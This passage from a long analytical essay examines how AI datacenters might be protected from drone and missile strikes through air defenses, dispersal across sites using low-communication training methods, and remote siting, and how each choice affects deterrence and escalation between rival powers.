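where d is in kilometers and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in meters. A radar on a 20-meter mast can see a drone at 100 meters from about 60 kilometers away. At 185 kilometers an hour, the drone arrives 19 minutes later. A cruise missile, which flies like a small jet, might approach at a height of 30 meters and a speed of 850 kilometers an hour. The same radar sees it at about 40 kilometers, which leaves less than three minutes.

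Defenders can counter drones by jamming their satellite navigation and radio links, shooting them with guns, or ramming them with small interceptor drones. Jamming has become less reliable because some new drones send no control signals. Stopping cruise missiles takes fighter aircraft or guided missiles. Radars carried by aircraft give more warning because they scan from above.

A ballistic missile climbs high and then falls along a predictable curve, so radars can see it from far away. But the warhead may fall at 2 kilometers a second and cover the last 40 kilometers in 20 seconds. Few interceptors are fast and accurate enough to hit it. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defense research group, calls the American Patriot the only system that has consistently worked against ballistic missiles in Ukraine.

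Hypersonic gliders are even harder to intercept. They fly lower than ballistic missiles, so ground radars detect them later, and they can turn, so the defender can't calculate in advance where they will land. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's claim that nobody can protect a surface datacenter from hypersonic missiles is plausible for gliders but less certain for other missiles called hypersonic. In 2023, a Patriot system in Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal, which Russia describes as hypersonic but which flies much more like an ordinary ballistic missile.

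The UAE's defense ministry published unusually detailed results for the first ten days of March. *Six fatalities and 122 injuries reported as UAE intercepts missiles and drones* (Ata, 2026) reports that, by the ministry's count, defenders intercepted 1,385 of 1,475 Iranian drones, or 94 percent, and the other 90 fell inside the country. Of 262 ballistic missiles, defenders destroyed 241, 19 fell into the sea, and 2 landed on Emirati territory. These are a government's figures about its own performance, and no one outside the ministry can say how many of the 90 drones hit their targets. But the UAE lost two AWS sites even while, by its own account, it was intercepting nearly all the drones.

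If each drone has a 6 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n drones does is 1 − 0.94ⁿ. The table compares this defense with one that stops 99 percent of drones.

| Drones sent at one site | Chance that at least one gets through a 94 percent defense | Chance that at least one gets through a 99 percent defense |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 | 95 percent | 39 percent |
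| 100 | Over 99 percent | 63 percent |

The formula assumes that each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others. In a real attack, drones arriving together can overwhelm the guns or use up the ammunition, so later ones are more likely to get through. But even an imperfect defense is useful to an owner, because one small warhead would not destroy a gigawatt campus. Out of 100 drones, a 94 percent defense would let through about six and a 99 percent defense about one, which could be the difference between months of repairs and a damaged roof.

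### What an interception costs

The newest Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, according to U.S. Army budget documents. Western analysts usually estimate that a Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia also uses, costs between $20,000 and $50,000. A defender who fires one Patriot at each Shahed therefore spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker.

This is why Ukraine developed cheaper weapons. Ukrainian manufacturers advertise interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $3,000 and the defender launches three at every Shahed, stopping 100 Shaheds takes $900,000 of interceptors, about a quarter of what the attacker spent. These are sellers' prices, and they leave out the radars and trained crews. If they are roughly right, defense against drones can pass Nitze's cost test, although Patriot interceptors used on drones fail it badly.

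Defenders do not yet have a cheap way to stop missiles. Suppose an attacker launches a $2 million ballistic missile and the defender fires two $4 million Patriot interceptors at it to be safe. The defender spends four times as much as the attacker.

An owner would compare the cost of the defense with the value of the datacenter. A complete Patriot battery with its missiles costs around $1 billion, about 2 percent of the price of a gigawatt AI site. That would be a reasonable price in Abu Dhabi, but interceptors are scarce. The main manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, delivered only about 600 of the newest ones in 2025. If defenders had fired two at each of the 262 missiles that the UAE counted in ten days, they would have used 524, most of a year's production. Armies and cities also need these interceptors.

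### Who would provide the defense

Company guards can watch for drones, but aviation law generally forbids jamming them or shooting them down without official permission, as Stokel-Walker explains. In most countries, only the armed forces may own missile interceptors. A datacenter therefore gets serious air defense only if the government decides to provide it.

Jesse Marks, whose essay Jones cites, wants Gulf governments to protect AI datacenters with air defenses. He argues that these sites are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the oil refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states already defend. A refinery may be easier to repair than a datacenter after a small fire, but Marks is right that governments should be responsible for defending datacenters. The Atlantic Council (2026) makes a similar case for Ukraine, where designating cloud sites as critical infrastructure would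 give them priority for air defenses and electricity.

Russia has gone furthest in telling owners how to protect their datacenters. The digital ministry's recommendations of October 21 include nets, signal jammers and camouflage, according to TechRadar's *Russland ønsker å kamuflere datasentre for å beskytte dem mot bombing* (2026) ("Russia wants to camouflage datacenters to protect them from bombing"). Roman Chustuzian, of the investment company KAMA FLOW, estimates that nets, sensors, other protection and backup connections would add 5 to 10 percent to a site's cost, and that a site could lose 87 percent of its value after an attack. He doesn't explain either figure. His cost estimate is far below the 30 to 40 percent extra for burial, as one would expect for measures that stop only small weapons. Rostelecom says it is working with the Russian armed forces to protect its infrastructure.

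Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* mentions drone defenses near new sites in the Gulf as an alternative to underground construction. American owners have mostly prepared for other dangers. John Bekisz, of the security consultancy Guidepost, told Jones that protection from missiles "has not been the top priority" and that companies worry more about car bombs and smuggled explosives. He expects governments to set minimum security standards, which would bring business to consultancies like his. Bisnow, which covers commercial property, reports that the Foreign Policy Research Institute wants the United States to treat military strikes on its datacenters as a serious and imminent threat.

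### What a rival can tell from a defense

Like shallow burial, drone defenses should worry a great power very little, because nets, guns and interceptor drones will not stop its cruise or ballistic missiles.

Small drones are an exception. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's strategic bombers at their bases with small drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks. The Cipher Brief's *Ukraine’s Defense May Hinge on Offensive Operations* points out that cheap drones can now threaten a major power's nuclear forces, and that a non-state group might stage such an attack to provoke a war between others. A great power could attack a rival's datacenter in the same way, and might want to because drones are more certain to work than hacking and harder to trace than missiles. Good drone defenses would mostly remove this option, leaving fewer choices short of missiles. But, as with shallow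 burial, the protection against third parties seems to matter more.

Soviet planners had reason to distrust Sentinel, the limited American missile defense against China, because the United States could expand it. A government cannot expand nets and guns into a missile defense. Patriot batteries are more like Sentinel, because a government can add more and connect them to better radars.

The location of air defenses can settle much of the doubt about whom they are meant to stop. Patriots around a campus in Abu Dhabi have an obvious purpose, since Iran is just across the Gulf and has fired hundreds of missiles at the UAE. The same batteries in Wisconsin would be hard to explain as protection against Iran or a terrorist group. North Korea could reach Wisconsin only with intercontinental missiles, which Patriots can't reliably stop. China or Russia could use cruise missiles launched from submarines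 or bombers, and would probably prefer them to an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, which American commanders might mistake for a nuclear attack. Defenses against cruise missiles deep inside the United States would therefore be the clearest sign that the owner was preparing for an attack by a great power.

A rival would also look at which sites get protected. A government that defends its refineries, power stations and cloud datacenters alike, as Marks proposes, is probably protecting its economy. A rival would have more reason to suspect a bid for dominance if the best interceptors went to the one campus training the most capable model, ahead of air bases and cities. The suspicion would be stronger if the company running that campus cut it off from outside networks at about the same time. Neither step would be proof, because an ordinary fear of sabotage could also explain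 both.

Even then, the rival could keep its ability to attack by buying more missiles, at modest cost. Suppose the defense stops 90 percent of missiles and the rival plans to fire 20, so that two get through. If the defense improves to 95 percent, the rival needs to fire 40 for two to get through. At $2 million each, the additional 20 would cost $40 million, a small fraction of the price of one Patriot battery.

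## How much protection comes from spreading computation over many sites?

A rival with enough missiles to overwhelm the defenses around one campus would find it harder to destroy the same chips spread over twenty sites. Dispersal already protects ordinary cloud services. For example, Amazon's Gulf customers who had kept copies in other regions rebuilt their services there. Whether dispersal can protect a training run depends on how well chips hundreds of kilometers apart can work on the same model.

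### Why training favors one site

Engineers usually divide a training run by data. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, reads a different portion of the text, and computes a gradient, which is a long list of how much each weight should change. The groups average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy before starting the next step. This keeps the copies identical, but every group must wait for the slowest one. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers point out that a single failed chip can stall the whole system, and that in very large systems some chip is always failing.

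Distance makes the waiting worse. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each number in the gradient takes up two bytes. One site then has to send another 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, this takes

16,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000,000 = 160 seconds.

If each step needs 10 seconds of computing and each exchange of results between sites takes 160 seconds, exchanging after every step would stretch a run planned for 100 days to 1,700 days, or more than four and a half years. If the sites exchange results only once every 500 steps, they spend 160 seconds sending for every 5,000 seconds of computing. That adds about 3 percent, so the run takes a little over 103 days.

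A company can train a model across distant sites if it builds much faster links between them or finds a way for the sites to work longer without exchanging data.

### Building faster links

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives an example of the first approach, a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometers of fiber would connect them. The model has 72 trillion weights, and the sites synchronize about every 5 seconds. Light needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the whole length of the fiber. The volume of data is the bigger problem, because each link would need about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. With such links, synchronizing would take less than a quarter of a second and lengthen the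 run by at most 5 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of constructing the datacenters. That is about $41 million per gigawatt, compared with the $3 to $6 billion that burial might add.

Companies have begun to do this with fewer sites. According to TechInformed, Microsoft opened its Fairwater datacenter near Atlanta in October 2025 and connected it to the Wisconsin site over a network that it had expanded by 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site has 636 megawatts of computing hardware, equivalent to about 769,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, manager Alistair Speirs says that instead of a single site training the model, "it's a network of sites supporting that one job." Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two datacenters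 1,000 kilometers apart. Google and OpenAI have also combined several datacenters to train frontier models, though Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the distances between them are not public.

Most companies still prefer one big campus, partly because building in several states means dealing with several sets of permits and regulators. But the difficulty of getting enough electricity at one site encourages them to spread out. Epoch AI says that requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid take over 55 months to process, and that utilities prefer several moderate customers to one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. It expects companies to use single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to split projects above 10 gigawatts among sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Such dispersal would leave a rival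 with perhaps a dozen or two large targets.

### Synchronizing less often

The best-known method for training over slower links is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google researchers introduced in 2023. Every site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. It then sends only the difference between its new weights and the ones it started with. A central program averages the differences and updates the shared model, and the sites start again from the updated version.

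For example, suppose one weight starts at 0.50. After 500 steps it has reached 0.56 at one site and 0.52 at another, so the average change is 0.04 and both sites restart from 0.54. DiLoCo also carries forward some of the change from earlier rounds, which worked much better than plain averaging in the researchers' experiments.

Each site trains its copy of the model on different text, so the copies diverge, and the average of their changes is not quite the change they would have made by training together. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as a drawback of the method, because the resulting model gets worse the longer the sites train separately.

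Engineers can make each exchange smaller as well as less frequent. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each participant divide its list of changes into chunks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest from each. A chunk normally takes 131,072 bits. Each number sent needs 2 bits for its rough size and 12 for its position, so a compressed chunk takes 896 bits, about 146 times fewer. Participants kept a record of what they had left out and added it to later messages. Because they also synchronized only every 30 steps, they sent roughly 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full gradients at every step.

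Sites can also send the model in pieces while they continue computing. Google's newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, divides the weights into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step, so every weight is up to date within 24 steps. In the trillion-weight example, each fragment would take 6.7 seconds to send over the 100-gigabit link, which is less than the 10-second step, so the chips would never have to wait.

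### What these methods have achieved

The first DiLoCo experiments used at most eight chips and models with 60 to 400 million weights, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026). A later project, Photon, trained models with up to 7 billion weights at five sites on different continents. Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo on models with up to 9 billion weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary account, reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model in four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

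Covenant-72B is much larger, with 72 billion weights. Volunteers, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it together over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of words). It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a datacenter on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower on a test of common-sense sentence completion, 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models learned from different data, so these scores do not isolate the effect of distance. LLaMA-2 is also an older model, from 2023. Covenant-72B took about 475 billion trillion operations to train, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token. That is roughly a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

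Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found a similar gap for other projects that train over the internet. Their compute has been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would have trouble gathering enough chips, and the companies that have the chips can afford better links.

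Researchers disagree about how much computing these methods waste. Epoch AI, citing experiments from 2025, estimates that using eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the chips, so a 100-day run would take 150 days. It suggests that 10,000 participants might need six times as much compute. Google found almost no loss with eight groups of chips. Its 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. One likely reason is that Google's groups refreshed each weight every 24 steps instead of every few hundred. Nobody has published such a comparison for a frontier model.

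Dispersal might even save time, because chip failures interrupt training less when the chips work in independent groups. Google simulated a run on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work 58 percent of the time. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised the figure to 88 percent, so a hundred days of useful work would take 114 days instead of 172. A company could get this benefit by dividing the chips on a single campus into groups. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to perfect the methods that make dispersal easy, and a rival could infer little about their intentions from their use of these methods.

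Some training doesn't require sites to stay synchronized. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists several kinds of work that now go into a model, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and software adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Distant sites can generate those attempts with a copy of the model that is a few updates old. As developers use more of their compute this way, they can move more of the work away from the main site with little loss of efficiency.

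### What an attacker would gain by hitting one site

In ordinary training across several sites, losing one stops the others until engineers reorganize the run and restart it from a saved copy. With a method like Google's, the other sites keep working. If an attacker destroyed the largest site in Epoch AI's 23-site example, the project would lose 800 of its 10,000 megawatts and run about 8 percent slower. The attacker would have to destroy at least seven sites to halve the compute. Because each site holds the whole model, the attacker would have to destroy every copy to erase the training progress.

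Google's design still relies on a central program to merge the updates. That program runs on ordinary processors and needs far less hardware than the training, so an owner could prepare a replacement elsewhere.

### How long would a strike delay a project?

Chips that belong to other projects also matter, because a government could give them to a damaged project. In 2026 an analyst posted a quantitative study of such strikes on the forum LessWrong. The analyst chose an amount of effective compute that a superintelligence project might need. Effective compute counts better software as extra hardware, so if a new training method needs half as many operations, the same chips count as twice as many. The analyst then projected when American and Chinese developers would reach that amount, using published forecasts of chip production and a model of software progress by the AI Futures Project, a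 forecasting group, and removed chips from the projection to estimate the delay. In the study, China had 9 percent of the world's compute at the time of the strike.

The lightest strikes in the study hit either a rival's largest datacenters or the factories that make advanced chips. Medium strikes hit both. The heaviest strikes destroy 90 percent of existing compute and then 90 percent of the new compute that comes online each month.

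Destroying datacenters alone did little to delay superintelligence, even when the attacker wiped out 90 percent of a country's compute, because developers install more each year than the year before. Attacks on the chip supply caused delays almost ten times as long at their peak, but only if they came early. By the time anyone has clear evidence that superintelligence is near, its developers already own most of the chips they need. When the attacker hit both targets, the delay shrank more slowly as the attack came later, and continued destruction worked best. No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Across all cases, the analyst suggests assuming a delay of one to five years.

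The analyst says that a few dozen sites hold most of a country's compute. The real number may be higher, since the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold only 44 percent of the world's compute. More sites would strengthen the conclusion, because the attacker would need more missiles to destroy the same share.

Governments could also pool the compute that survived a strike. In the study's model, the victim can hand nine-tenths of its remaining compute to the leading company, which uses all of it for research. In the medium case this almost cancelled the damage. Suppose, for example, that the leading company owns 20 percent of the country's compute and a strike destroys half of everything. Nine-tenths of the rest is 45 percent of the original total, so the company ends up with more than twice what it had. It would be worse off only if the strike destroyed more than about 78 percent of the country's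 compute.

Chips scattered among hundreds of smaller datacenters can run separate experiments immediately, but pooling them for one large training run requires either fast dedicated links, which those sites may not have, or low-communication methods that nobody has proved at that scale. The study may therefore overstate how quickly a country could resume its largest runs, at least until someone proves those methods work.

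### If chips stop coming, or software slows

The study's finding that the effects of an attack fade depends on new chips arriving on schedule. Suppose a country's compute triples every year and an attacker destroys 90 percent of it. If deliveries continue as planned, the country regains its old total in 7 months. It reaches three times that total about 3 months later than it would have without the attack, and a year after the original date for reaching it, the shortfall has almost disappeared.

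Deliveries might not continue as planned, because investors and insurers may not want to pay for buildings that a foreign military has just shown it will bomb. The analyst acknowledges this but assumes that the victim's government spends whatever it takes to stay on schedule. If deliveries fell to a tenth of what was planned, regaining the old total would take 25 months instead of 7.

Software progress matters just as much. The table shows the delay in months for a project that was one year from its goal when the strike came, with its chips and software efficiency each tripling every year. These are simplified calculations, not results from the study.

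| After a strike that destroys 90 percent of compute | Software improves as before | Software improves at half the pace | Software stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips arrive as planned | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| New chips arrive at a tenth of the planned rate | 13 | 21 | 37 |

The same strike can thus cause a delay of two months or three years. The more realistic figure depends on where software improvements come from. If researchers find them mainly by running experiments, losing 90 percent of the chips would slow progress badly, and the right-hand columns apply. If AI systems find them with little computing, the left-hand column fits better, or software progress might speed up enough to make the delay even shorter. The study assumes that compute drives software progress, so it already includes some slowing. It also assumes that progress becomes very fast near the end, which is why the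 analyst thinks no attacker could hold back a determined rival indefinitely.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the threat of sabotage as a way to gain a few years, could accept nearly all of this. They would find it harder to say what those years would be worth. The analyst argues that a country whose datacenters had just been bombed would be less willing to negotiate. It would probably move its leading project to hardened sites under military control and put more effort into weapons.

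### A longer target list

A government that could stop a rival's project by destroying one campus might present the strike as a limited act and offer to talk the next day. The study's estimate of several dozen targets implies a much larger attack. Hitting 30 sites, with 20 missiles each to get past the defenses, would mean launching 600 missiles at the other country's territory. The victim could hardly tell this apart from the start of a general war, and the attacker would have to expect retaliation on the same scale.

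Dispersal should make leaders much less willing to attack. In the two-country example, it also lets a country that waits and is hit keep more of its program, so false alarms are less likely to start a fight. But a government that decided it had to stop a dispersed project could no longer do so with a limited strike. Whether dispersal is a net gain depends mostly on how likely a government is to reach that point. Anyone who thinks a limited strike would stay limited has reason to want that option. The nuclear warnings that Wildeford and Delaney cite suggest that even a single strike on a datacenter could escalate, which favors dispersal.

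Dispersal protects the two countries unevenly. The analyst considers a Chinese strike on American datacenters almost infeasible, because China would have to destroy far more sites with forces less able to reach them, and would damage the chip supply that it also depends on. American companies may also disperse more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI notes that China can power a giant site more easily because its long-distance lines can carry over 10 gigawatts, while weaker lines push American companies toward several smaller sites. If so, the United States, which has more compute, would become harder to attack while China's compute stayed concentrated. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that this kind of imbalance could lead to war.

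### Watching and stopping a dispersed project

A rival could still see the sites by satellite, because datacenters stay in one place and give off heat, unlike the MX missiles, which would have moved among mostly empty shelters. But satellite images don't show which datacenters are training a model together, so a rival that has counted the sites may not know how big the largest project is. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported a worry that decentralized training would make it much harder for governments to know who has enough compute to train a frontier model.

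Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates its own distant datacenters, as Microsoft does. In decentralized training, many independent contributors pool their machines and no central body controls the run. Decentralized training is much harder to supervise, because a regulator has no central operator to contact and the other machines carry on if one goes offline. Kryś and colleagues warn that this could remove the option of shutting down a dangerous model, whether in training or in use. No project had become fully decentralized when they wrote, and Covenant-72B still depended on a validator to choose which contributions counted.

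They also stress that low-communication methods do not reduce the compute that a frontier model needs. The biggest companies can adopt any useful method themselves and will still have far more chips, so limits on chip exports remain effective. Epoch AI similarly considers large sites on a dedicated fiber network fairly easy for governments to regulate. For now, then, dispersing a frontier project makes it somewhat harder for a rival to understand but does not hide it. Low-communication methods could eventually allow a project to run across hundreds of modest datacenters, connected by ordinary links and mixed in with commercial work, which would be easier to hide.

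### Cost and speed

Whether dispersal passes Nitze's cost comparison depends on how much it slows the training run. In Epoch AI's example, connecting the sites costs about $18 million each. That is less than the $40 million an attacker would spend on twenty missiles per site, at $2 million apiece. But if the run takes 5 percent longer, the defender also wastes computing capacity equal to 500 megawatts, worth about $25 billion at current prices, or more than $1 billion per site. Epoch AI treats the 5 percent as a worst case, because sites can send data while they compute.

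Either great power could afford the missiles, so their price matters less here than price did for interceptors. The main drawback of attacking is the risk of a much larger war, and dispersal raises that risk for less money than burial or air defense does.

Dispersal could also speed up the race. Burying a datacenter slows a project down, but Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to help the leading companies get around energy shortages and keep growing. A government that objected would have trouble showing that the purpose was military, because the same network would be worth building even if there were no threat of attack.

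Dispersal does much less against quieter kinds of sabotage. Every additional site with a copy of the model is another place from which an insider or a hacker might steal it. Because updates from many sites are merged, someone who tampers with one site can also influence the shared model, unless the owner checks each contribution. Since anyone could join their project, Lidin and colleagues scaled every participant's update against the typical size so that none could dominate. A company running its own sites could add stronger checks, but it would have more staff and equipment to watch. A rival that could no longer stop a dispersed project with a few missiles could still use the mildest options that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, and might have more chances to do so.

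## Does building far from cities make an attack less harmful or more likely?

Spreading a project over twenty sites protects the project, but people still live near each site. Some strategists therefore want builders to put datacenters where few people live. Remote siting is meant to limit what else a missile destroys, not to stop the missile, so that one strike on a datacenter is less likely to grow into a war between nuclear powers.

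### The model of the missile fields

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, took the idea of remote siting from the nuclear age, when the United States kept missile silos away from big cities. It put its Minuteman missiles under farms and ranches in states such as Montana and North Dakota. The Soviet Union could have attacked them without destroying Chicago, which might have given an American president a reason to spare Moscow.

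Placing missile fields far from cities protected people less than one might expect. To destroy a silo, a warhead has to explode near the ground, which throws up radioactive dust that the wind can carry for hundreds of kilometers. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of Congress, estimated that a Soviet attack on American silos could kill between 2 and 20 million people. With that many deaths, a president could hardly have treated the attack as a limited strike.

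The idea suits datacenters better. An attacker trying to keep the fight small would use conventional warheads, which leave no fallout and seldom kill people more than a few hundred meters away. Moving a datacenter from a city block to a field several kilometers from the nearest houses therefore provides most of the benefit, and moving it another hundred kilometers adds little. A finished datacenter also employs few people for its size.

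Construction sites are much more crowded. A gigawatt campus takes thousands of workers to build, and owners often keep adding buildings for years. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) describes workers streaming out of a cluster of datacenter building sites in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, on a Friday lunchtime. A government that wants to stop a project early would probably attack while workers are still there, though it could strike at night or warn them first.

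Remote siting might also make retaliation less dangerous. A commenter on Delaney's essay argued that a country whose AI project had been sabotaged could respond with sabotage of its own instead of widening the conflict. If both countries have remote datacenters, each can retaliate against a target that is neither a city nor a military base. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex roughly followed this pattern, but Russia then attacked another Ukrainian datacenter.

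### A cheaper attack

Leaders may also be readier to order an attack that would kill fewer people. NATO had a similar argument in 1977 about neutron warheads, which would have killed Soviet tank crews with radiation while doing less blast damage to nearby West German towns. Supporters thought Soviet leaders would take the threat more seriously because NATO would be less afraid to carry it out. Critics disliked the warheads because NATO would be less afraid to use them. President Carter postponed production in 1978.

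Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker would lose 1,000 units in a general war. A strike on a datacenter in a city has a 10 percent chance of starting that war, and a strike on a remote site has a 2 percent chance. The attacker's expected loss from war is then 100 units for the city strike and 20 for the remote one. Stopping a bid for dominance is worth 60 units to the attacker, and stopping an ordinary commercial datacenter is worth 5. The attacker strikes if the gain is larger than the expected loss.

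| What the rival believes about the site | Gain from stopping it | Site in a city | Remote site |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly a bid for dominance | 60 | Holds back | Strikes |
| It is certainly commercial | 5 | Holds back | Holds back |
| There is one chance in three that it is a bid for dominance | 23 | Holds back | Strikes |

An owner can bid for dominance without expecting an attack if its datacenter is in a city, but not if the site is remote. If the owner of a remote site understands this, it will give up the bid and nobody will strike, which is the result that supporters of MAIM want. But the rival will also attack a remote site whenever it thinks the chance of a bid is above about 27 percent, so the owner of an ordinary business could lose its datacenter because of a suspicion it can't disprove.

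Remote siting therefore strengthens deterrence when the rival can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, and when the owner believes the threat and can back down in time. It is more likely to invite attack when the rival has to guess which projects are dangerous. It also makes attacks easier for those with other motives, such as Iran, which would have struck Amazon's Gulf datacenters even if American companies had given up superintelligence.

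Even so, remote siting could make war less likely overall. With the percentages above, it would do so as long as a strike became less than five times as likely. If the chance of a strike rises from 1 to 4 percent, the chance of war falls from 0.1 to 0.08 percent. If the chance of a strike rises to 8 percent, the chance of war rises to 0.16 percent. The owner may see this differently, since a strike could destroy $50 billion of its buildings and equipment wherever they are.

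### Remote from what?

A site can be far from people, far from an enemy's weapons or far from other infrastructure, and these goals often conflict. The Chinese region around Chengdu and Chongqing is about 1,000 kilometers from the sea, which makes it hard for American ships and aircraft to reach, but more than 50 million people live there. Ulanqab has fewer than 2 million people but is only about 450 kilometers from the coast. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly about 1,600 kilometers, so one launched from an American ship in the Yellow Sea could reach Ulanqab.

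Distance gives defenders more warning of missiles, but it offers little protection from saboteurs. When Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones hidden in trucks in 2025, one of the bases was more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine.

Distance can also push an attacker toward more dangerous weapons. Delaney notes that if China fired its longest-range missiles, Americans do not seem to have a way to know that the strike was non-nuclear. This problem would be worst near American nuclear forces, and the emptiest parts of the country include the missile fields. Epoch AI counts four large AI sites in Nebraska. The state also has Minuteman silos in its west and, near Omaha, the headquarters of U.S. Strategic Command, which would direct a nuclear war. American commanders might mistake a missile aimed at a datacenter there for the start of an attack on their nuclear deterrent. Delaney therefore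 recommends separating datacenters from critical military and civilian infrastructure as well as from people.

A frontier site needs so much power that an attacker would find it hard to avoid civilian infrastructure. If the site shares a grid with nearby towns, an attack on its substation could also cut off power to their hospitals and water pumps. Meta is building its Hyperion campus in rural northeastern Louisiana, but one of the gas plants meant to supply it is planned for the same site as the Waterford 3 nuclear reactor, about 40 kilometers from New Orleans. An attacker who targeted that plant instead of the campus could hit the reactor by mistake and endanger the city.

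An owner can avoid this by building its own power plant beside the datacenter. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that American developers are doing so faster than those in most other major economies, because it lets them avoid waiting for a grid connection. Such a site may depend on one gas pipeline. An attacker could cut the pipeline in open country and stop the chips without killing anyone, and a repair crew might restore the supply within weeks. This weakness suits people who want mild ways to interrupt a dangerous project. An owner worried about terrorists would want a second pipeline or a grid connection as a backup.

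A lone site is also easier to watch. Analysts at Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* project have followed Huawei's campus near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, through seven detailed satellite images. They used the blurred colors of turning fans on one building's cooling towers and the cars parked in front to judge that the building was operating. Analysts can also do this in cities, but heat and traffic from neighboring buildings make it harder.

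Guards can also fence off a wide area around an isolated site and question any stranger who comes near. But if an attack does get through, the nearest town may have only a few fire engines, and fire caused much of the damage to Yandex's datacenter at Sasovo. To keep remote sites safe from terrorists, a government would need to pay for emergency services there as well as guards.

### Where companies are building

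Most large AI datacenters in the United States are neither in big cities nor very far from them. By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI sites, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware. It now ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 ahead of New Carlisle. The five largest, which hold 28 percent of that capacity, have very different surroundings:

| Site | Computing hardware (megawatts) | Surroundings |
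|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 | A city of about 600,000 people |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | Farmland beside a town of about 2,000 |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 824 | A city of about 130,000 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | A suburb of Columbus |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Georgia | 636 | An outer suburb of Atlanta |

Texas has 15 of the sites Epoch AI tracks, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. Many new ones are in the Midwest and South, near major power lines and fiber networks.

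Datacenters of all kinds are moving into the countryside. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, most planned data centers in the U.S. are in rural areas*, which uses data from February 2026, reports that 67 percent of planned American sites are rural, compared with 13 percent of those already operating. These figures probably overstate the shift. Pew counts land that owners are only holding for later use, and The Daily Yonder, a news site about rural America, points out that Pew's definition of "rural" is fairly broad. A field at the edge of a suburb can qualify. ConstructConnect's *Pew Research: 67% of Planned U.S. Data Centers Headed to Rural America* reports that 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of an operating datacenter and that the planned ones would raise this to 42 percent, or roughly 14 million more people. Few of those additional people would be close enough for a conventional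 warhead to hurt them.

Older cloud computing is still concentrated around a few cities. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center Locations* (2026) finds that Northern Virginia and the Beijing area together hold 17 percent of the capacity of the world's largest cloud datacenters. Northern Virginia is next to Washington and contains the Pentagon, so an attack on a datacenter there would be especially hard to present as limited.

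In early 2022 China launched Eastern Data, Western Compute, its official policy of moving computing inland. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which says the government also wants datacenters to use surplus wind and solar power there. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* counts more than thirty datacenters in one industrial zone in Ulanqab. Companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei have gone to the city for its cheap electricity, cool climate and fast connections.

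Not all of China's sites are as remote as the slogan implies. ChinaTalk's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake* notes that three of the eight regions the government chose are on the outskirts of the eastern megacities of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* likewise classes some planned clusters, such as Zhangjiakou, as near existing cities and others, including Ulanqab and Horinger, as farther away.

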